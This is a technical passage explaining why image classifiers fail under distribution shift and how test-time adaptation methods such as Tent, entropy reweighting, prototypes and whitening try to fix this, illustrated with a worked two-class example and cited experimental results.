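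These errors lie about 0.35 from the boundary. That is about a third of a standard deviation in the source but 3.5 standard deviations in the shrunken target, so whether they count as "near" depends on the unit. The distance is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the spread of the target features.

Kang and colleagues averaged over correct and incorrect predictions together, so their results don't show how confident the networks were in their incorrect ones. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives some indication by comparing how well various scores predict a network's accuracy on unlabeled shifted data. If errors reliably came with low confidence, a network's average confidence should fall along with its accuracy.

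On CIFAR-10-C, average confidence accounted for 92% of the variance in accuracy across corruptions. The figure was 77% on Office-Home and only 44% on PACS, averaged over three networks. For ResNet-50 on PACS it was 7%. At least some of the errors on new styles of image are probably confident, despite the general trend that Kang and colleagues found. (A score can also fail here because confidence on correct answers varies between styles.)

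### Do the classes move closer together?

Xie and colleagues proposed a score based on the features instead. They group the target points by the class that the old head predicts, find the centre of each group, and measure how far these centres are from the centre of all points:

S = log[ Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

Here m_j is the number of points in group j, μ_j is the group's centre, μ is the overall centre, and k is the number of classes. They call this the *dispersion score*. A high score means the predicted classes lie far apart.

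The score doesn't measure linear separability, because it depends on the old head's predictions. In the worked example, the sum divided by the number of points falls from 4.1 before the shift to 1.1 at a shift of 3, although the true centres are still 4 apart. It falls because the old head now puts most of class A in the same group as class B, which moves the overall centre close to that group's centre. With true labels, the value would be 4.0 in both cases.

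Comparing the two versions therefore helps to show whether the classes themselves have moved closer together. Xie and colleagues made this comparison for corrupted images. The table gives the share of variance in target accuracy that each version accounts for, averaged over three networks:

| Target data | Dispersion of predicted classes | Dispersion of true classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 97% | 97% |
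| CIFAR-100-C | 96% | 95% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 97% | 96% |
| PACS | 86% | not given |
| Office-31 | 84% | not given |
| Office-Home | 85% | not given |

On corrupted images, the true classes lie closer together when accuracy is lower. If the corruption had only shifted all features by the same amount, the distances between the centres of the true classes would not have changed. The smaller distances agree with the probe results in which new heads removed only a small part of the error on corrupted images.

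Smaller distances between the centres could also mean that all the features had shrunk, which wouldn't reduce separability. But then the points within each class would move closer together too. Xie and colleagues found almost no relation between target error and this compactness for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C. The class centres seem to approach one another while the spread within the classes stays large, so the classes overlap more. (The compactness measure uses predicted classes, so it may miss some changes in the true ones.)

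The size of the displacement predicted accuracy poorly. By one common measure, two sets of corrupted images were almost equally far from the source features (223.4 and 224.0), but the network's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other. A displacement changes predictions only when it moves features across the boundary, so a small one can change many predictions and a large one parallel to the boundary changes none.

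For PACS, Office-31 and Office-Home, a misplaced boundary and classes that have moved closer together would both lower the score on predicted classes, so the score can't distinguish between them. With target labels, the new heads recovered much of the lost accuracy on PACS and Office-Home, which is better evidence of a misplaced boundary on those two datasets.

### Does a gap mark the right boundary?

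The worked example makes a gap between the classes seem a more reliable guide to the boundary than it often is. Its two bell curves stay four standard deviations apart at every shift, and the points are about a quarter as dense midway between them as at their centres. In this example, the best boundary is therefore always the sparsest place between the classes.

When the classes overlap more, the gap between them becomes shallower. If the best head is right 95% of the time on two equally common bell-shaped classes, the density midway between their centres is about half the density at the centres. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, there is no dip, even though the best head is right 84% of the time.

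The example with birds and backgrounds has this problem. The core feature's class centres are two standard deviations apart, so the combined distribution has a single peak and no gap. The background feature takes only two values, so the only gap in the data separates land from water. A boundary placed there would classify half the examples correctly in a target where the background is uninformative.

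Real retraining data often have no empty gap where a linear boundary could go, either. *Thumb on the Scale* describes the held-out data used in last-layer retraining as frequently inseparable, even though small samples are easy to separate in high dimensions. In such data, there could still be a region with relatively few points, but no flat, empty region between the classes.

Xie and colleagues also tried replacing the predicted classes in their score with clusters found by K-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance without using the head or any labels. This score predicted accuracy less well, especially when there were more classes. The reason may be that the natural groups in the target features don't match the classes well, but K-means can also miss clusters that exist.

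Adversarial images can form widely separated groups that do not match the true classes. As the attack on a CIFAR-10 network grew stronger, the groups in Xie and colleagues' feature plots moved further apart, but more images fell in the wrong group. The dispersion score based on predicted classes therefore failed to predict the fall in accuracy. Its mean squared error was 1.36, compared with 0.48 for a version that used true labels.

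## Can the right boundary be found without labels?

A target probe uses target labels to find a better head. In *test-time adaptation*, a trained network gets only unlabelled target inputs, usually while it is in use, so the method has to infer where the boundary is from something else, such as a gap between groups of features.

Unlabelled features alone aren't enough to find the right boundary, because they don't show which class belongs on which side. In the worked example, source classes A and B sit at −2 and +2. Adding 3 to every point puts A at 1 and B at 5, while replacing every x with 3 − x puts A at 5 and B at 1. The unlabelled points are the same in both cases, but the correct labels are swapped. The same problem occurs with real images in CIFAR-Flip, where Lee and colleagues kept the images and renumbered the classes. Training a new head with labels fixes it easily, but no method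 could even detect the change without them. Methods without labels therefore have to assume that the source head's predictions still help identify which group is which class.

### Entropy minimisation

The usual method makes the network's predictions more confident. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p_k is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In *TENT*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed lowering this entropy on the test inputs, with no other loss and no source data. They chose entropy because, on corrupted images, confident predictions were more often correct.

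Their method, Tent, works through the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the features. For every batch of target inputs, it does the following:

1. Recompute each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the batch, in place of the values stored during source training.
2. Normalise the channel and apply a learned scale γ and shift β, so that x becomes γ(x − μ)/σ + β, and make the predictions.
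3. Change γ and β by one gradient step that lowers the batch's average entropy.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The rest of the network, including the head, stays fixed. Tent also changes the features in earlier layers, so it can make corrections that no new head on the original features could.

On the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced the error of a 26-layer ResNet from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of the gain came from the new means and standard deviations, which alone reduced the error to 17.3%. Entropy minimisation reduced it by another 3 points. On ImageNet-C, entropy minimisation reduced the error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

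Other shifts gave mixed results. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, error fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, it rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on both labelled source images and unlabelled target images reached 38.7% error on that same shift, so a better classifier was possible without target labels. Tent also did not improve results on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the close replicas of the original test sets.

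### Entropy minimisation in the two-class example

Tent's first step alone would solve the worked example, because subtracting the target mean undoes the shift. We can see what entropy minimisation contributes by leaving out that step and letting the method change only one number, t, which it adds to every feature. The head stays fixed and gives class B a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)).

*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the probability p of one class is log((1 − p)/p). This is negative when p is above one half, so lowering the entropy raises the probability that is already larger. Each point therefore pushes the features towards its own side of the boundary. Points far from the boundary contribute almost nothing because their entropy is already near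 zero, so the features move towards whichever side has more points close to the boundary.

Starting from the old boundary at 0, with unlimited data and small steps, the results are:

| Shift | Points called B before | Error before | Error after | Best head's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 15% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 85% | 35% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 50% | 2.3% |

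With a shift of 1, the centre of class A is at −1, still on the correct side of the boundary. More points lie just to the left of the boundary than just to the right, so the features move back until the boundary is in the gap. With a shift of 2.5, the centre of class A is at 0.5, and the features move further right until the head classifies every point as B. The outcome changes at a shift of about 2, where half of class A has crossed the boundary and the head classifies 75% of all points as B.

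A target probe would score 97.7% in every row, so good separability doesn't guarantee that entropy minimisation will help, even with an obvious gap between the classes. Average entropy is low when few points lie near the boundary, and even fewer points lie outside both classes than between them. The method finds the gap only if it starts on the right side of class A's centre.

It also needs a large enough gap between the classes. Suppose the source means are −1 and +1 instead, again with variance 1, and the head is the best one for these classes. Their combined distribution has a single peak, as in the earlier example with overlapping classes, so the average entropy is highest at the best boundary. Any imbalance in a random batch moves the features away from that boundary, and the updates then move them further in the same direction. An optimal classifier with 84% accuracy ends up giving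 every point the same label, even though there was no shift to correct. With a well-calibrated head, the class centres have to be about 2.5 standard deviations apart to prevent this, and at that distance the best head is 89% accurate.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, simulated the case with means at −1 and +1. Entropy minimisation made the classifier predict a single class, both without a shift and after a shift of 1. Their alternative records the entropies that the original network produced on unlabelled source data, then adapts the network so that the target entropies follow the same distribution, rather than minimising them. In the simulation, it left the boundary almost unchanged when there was no shift and restored the accuracy after a shift of 1.

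Matching entropies removes the incentive to make every prediction certain, but adaptation can still start by moving the features in the wrong direction. In the worked example with a shift of 3, the average entropy is about 60% higher than on the source because class A now lies closer to the boundary. Moving the features further right lowers the entropy towards its source value, so small steps would probably move them that way at first.

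### Adapting only on misclassified images

The two-class example suggests that entropy minimisation depends on predictions near the boundary being mostly correct. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing the correct predictions. They split ImageNet images with moderate Gaussian noise into an adaptation set and a held-out set. They then removed every adaptation image whose true label was among the network's top k guesses, ran Tent on the rest, and measured accuracy on the held-out images.

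| Images used for adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 12.4 points |
| Only those the network first got wrong | 10.5 points |
| Only those whose true label was not in its top ten guesses | 7.9 points |

The images that the network initially classified correctly made up 45% of the set and had much lower entropy than average (1.85 against 2.84). Removing them reduced the gain by only 2 points, so the usual explanation, that the network learns about uncertain images from its confident, correct predictions, can't be the whole explanation.

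The two-class example would lead us to expect the opposite. After a shift of 1, nearly all its errors are A points to the right of the boundary. Adapting only on these would move the features further right until every A point was misclassified. With 1,000 classes and many adjustable channels, the updates evidently have a different effect.

Lin and colleagues compare entropy minimisation to K-means clustering. The network first assigns each input to a class, and the update then moves all inputs using the average gradient of the batch. An input can change class because of the other inputs in the batch, even though its own gradient only reinforces its current label. A change that partly undoes the noise might make many images easier to classify, including some whose current label is wrong. (If the gains include the effect of recomputing the means and standard deviations, part of them needs no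 such explanation, since that step doesn't use the predictions at all.)

Using several inputs at once seems to be essential. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.5% to 78.7% with batches of 20 images, but lowered it to 10.0%, the same as guessing, with one image at a time. They attribute this drop to the lack of other images to correct the first label. Means and standard deviations computed from one image are also unreliable, which may explain some of the drop.

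### Are the features clustered to begin with?

Press and colleagues also tracked the features over 50,000 steps of Tent on three collections of corrupted images. They restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes, grouped the features with K-means, and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They then measured the distance from the cluster centres to the class means of clean images.

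The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and after it had started to fall. While accuracy was rising, the cluster centres stayed about as far from the clean class means as before. Later they drifted away, and larger drifts were correlated with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Tight clusters therefore did not guarantee accuracy. K-means ignores the true labels, so the silhouette score can rise even when the clusters contain mixed classes.

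Before any adaptation, accuracy was lower where clustering was poorer. If shifts usually moved compact clusters across the boundary intact, accuracy could fall without the clustering getting worse. The result therefore suggests that shifts don't usually preserve clusters, at least for corrupted images. The classes may still have been linearly separable, but a method without labels relies on compact clusters much more than a probe does.

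Someone without labels also needs to know when adaptation is likely to fail. Press and colleagues used the poor initial clustering to estimate the network's original accuracy. They adapted the network and counted how many of 1,000 predictions changed, giving more weight to those that had been confident. Many changes indicated low original accuracy. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. The method needs no target labels, but it needs labelled images with other kinds of noise to learn how changed predictions relate to accuracy.

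### When one class takes over

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found a warning sign that is simpler to measure, namely the share of inputs that the network assigns to each class before adaptation. Their networks use group normalisation, which doesn't compute means across a batch, so entropy minimisation has to do more of the work. In the first two rows, a ResNet-50 trained on tumour images from one hospital adapts to two others:

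| Target | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet in heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The hospital results fit the two-class example, where a 65/35 split recovers and an 85/15 split collapses. At Hospital 5, the network labelled only 15% of the images as tumours although half of them were, so at least 70% of the tumours were already on the wrong side of the boundary. Foggy photographs apparently look enough like geysers for the same thing to happen among 1,000 classes. (The recovered split at Hospital 4 doesn't by itself prove that the individual predictions improved, since errors in both directions can cancel out.)

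Nielen and colleagues prevent the collapse by giving each predicted class the same total weight in the loss. If p(k) is the share of inputs that the network currently assigns to class k, and there are K classes, they minimise

average of H(x) / (K · p(k(x)))

where k(x) is the predicted class of input x. They estimate p(k) from each batch, combined with a running average of earlier batches. When there are 1,000 classes and only 64 images in a batch, a single batch would miss most classes.

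In the two-class example with a shift of 3, the head classifies 8% of the points as A. Each of those points now gets almost 12 times the weight of a point classified as B. They all lie near the boundary, so together they outweigh the points on the other side, and the features move back to the left. With enough data, this correction works in the example for any shift, but if the shift were very large, most batches would contain no points classified as A, so there would be nothing to reweight.

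The table shows some of the results. Accuracies on the medical datasets are balanced accuracies, which count every class equally:

| Target | Network | No adaptation | Tent | Reweighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, all pairs of hospitals | ResNet | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tumour images, all pairs of hospitals | Vision transformer | 87.0% | 87.4% | 95.6% |
| Mammograms | ResNet | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
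| Brain scans, three tumour types | ResNet | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-C, most severe level | ResNet | 31.4% | 32.2% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet-C, most severe level | Vision transformer | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.9% |

Tent's average gain on the tumour images was small, but its results varied widely between hospital pairs. It collapsed to about 50% accuracy on a substantial fraction of them, while the reweighted version didn't collapse on any. On the brain scans, where accuracy was low to begin with, neither method helped much.

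Equal reweighting assumes that the classes are equally common. If 90% of the target points in the two-class example belong to B and nothing has shifted, the head's 88/12 split of predictions is nearly right. Equal weighting corrects this split as if it were a bias, which moves the boundary about 1.4 units into class B and raises the error from 2.3% to about 26%. The tumour images are a favourable test because they are almost evenly divided between the classes. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the predicted shares can deteriorate when the class proportions are uneven over time. When they fed ImageNet-C to the vision transformer with one class dominating each batch, their method reached at most 56.2% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the competing method ROID.

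They say the collapse happens because the shift makes the clusters of different classes merge. The main text illustrates this with t-SNE and UMAP plots, in which many tumour images lie within the normal cluster. But overlap in such plots doesn't rule out linear separability. The coloured regions behind the points come from a nearest-neighbour classifier fitted to the two plotted coordinates, so they don't show the head's own boundary.

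Predictions can be skewed even when the clusters haven't merged. In the two-class example, the classes stay four standard deviations apart, but the predictions are still skewed and entropy minimisation collapses. A linear probe on the features from Hospital 5 could show whether the clusters have merged or only shifted. The high accuracy after reweighting suggests that the network still had access to the class information, but it doesn't show that the original last-layer features were separable, because adaptation changes every normalisation layer.

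### Prototypes and whitening

Other methods use the geometry of the features rather than making predictions more confident. T3A (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) keeps a *prototype* for each class, a typical feature vector that it updates as test inputs arrive. Lin and colleagues describe it as classifying each input by its distance to these prototypes. The prototypes depend on predicted labels because true labels are unavailable.

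A simple version of this idea works well in the two-class example. It computes the mean of the points that the old head classifies as A and the mean of those it classifies as B, puts a new boundary halfway between them, and repeats the process with the new boundary. With a shift of 3, the first two means are −0.5 and 3.3, so the boundary moves from 0 to 1.4. The error falls from 42% to 17% after the first round, 5% after the second and 2.4% after the third. Entropy minimisation fails on the same data because it responds only to points near the boundary. The means also depend on the distant points of class B, which move the boundary in the right direction.

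Prototypes don't solve the problem of which groups correspond to the classes. In the earlier example with birds and backgrounds, the same procedure lowers the target error from 34% to 16%, matching the best new head. But if the background feature is twice as large and carries the same information, the prototypes separate land from water instead, and the error rises to 50%. Rescaling the two features to equal variance also produces the wrong grouping. Distances depend directly on the units of the features, whereas a head trained with labels can compensate for those units with different weights.

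Whitening uses only the mean and covariance of the target features. DARE had to guess the target covariance, but when unlabelled target inputs are available, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose dropping the method's constraint and using the target's own covariance. The head doesn't need retraining, so a user could apply the correction as soon as a batch of inputs from the new domain arrived.

For a regression version of their model, they prove that the extra squared error shrinks as the number of source and target samples grows. The guarantee requires on the order of d² samples, where d is the number of features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so d² is about 4.2 million, while PACS has fewer than 10,000 images across all four domains. In their main experiments, they had to pull each estimated covariance matrix towards the identity matrix to keep the calculation stable.

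They report that whitening with unlabelled target data did not outperform methods designed for unsupervised adaptation, and suggest that the small samples may be why. Whitening also can't distinguish a shift in the features from a change in class proportions. If 90% of the target points in the two-class example belong to B and nothing has shifted, the target mean is 1.6. Subtracting that mean moves the boundary to 1.6 and raises the error from 2.3% to 31%.

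### How do the gains compare with those of a labelled head?

The next table compares the gains from heads trained with labels to the gains from methods that use no target labels. The two columns come from different experiments, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Shift | New head with target labels | Method without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| New image styles | 10 to 15 points (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 0 to 3 points (DARE, with no target data at all) |
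| CIFAR-10-C, most severe level | 6 to 9 points (Uselis and Oh, vision transformer) | 26.5 points (Wang and colleagues, ResNet-26) |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 21 points (Chen, Huang and colleagues) | 9 points (Nielen and colleagues, ResNet-50) |

DARE's small gain on new image styles is not a limit on what unlabelled data could achieve, because these results used none.

On the tumour images, the two methods reach similar accuracies, 95.1% with labels and 96.5% without. The labelled head gained more because its network started at 74.3%, while the hospital pairs started at an average of 87.4%. Unlabelled images were enough to correct most of the error here, helped by the even split between the two classes.

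On corrupted images the order is reversed, and Tent's error of 14.3% is well below the 25% to 30% that Uselis and Oh's labelled heads had on their networks. Some of that difference must come from the networks themselves, but Tent also corrects the features from the first normalisation layer onwards, before later layers can lose class information, which a new head can't do. Its low error on corrupted images therefore isn't evidence that it found a good boundary among the original last-layer features. Evidence of that would require a labelled head and a label-free head to reach similar accuracy on the same unadapted features.
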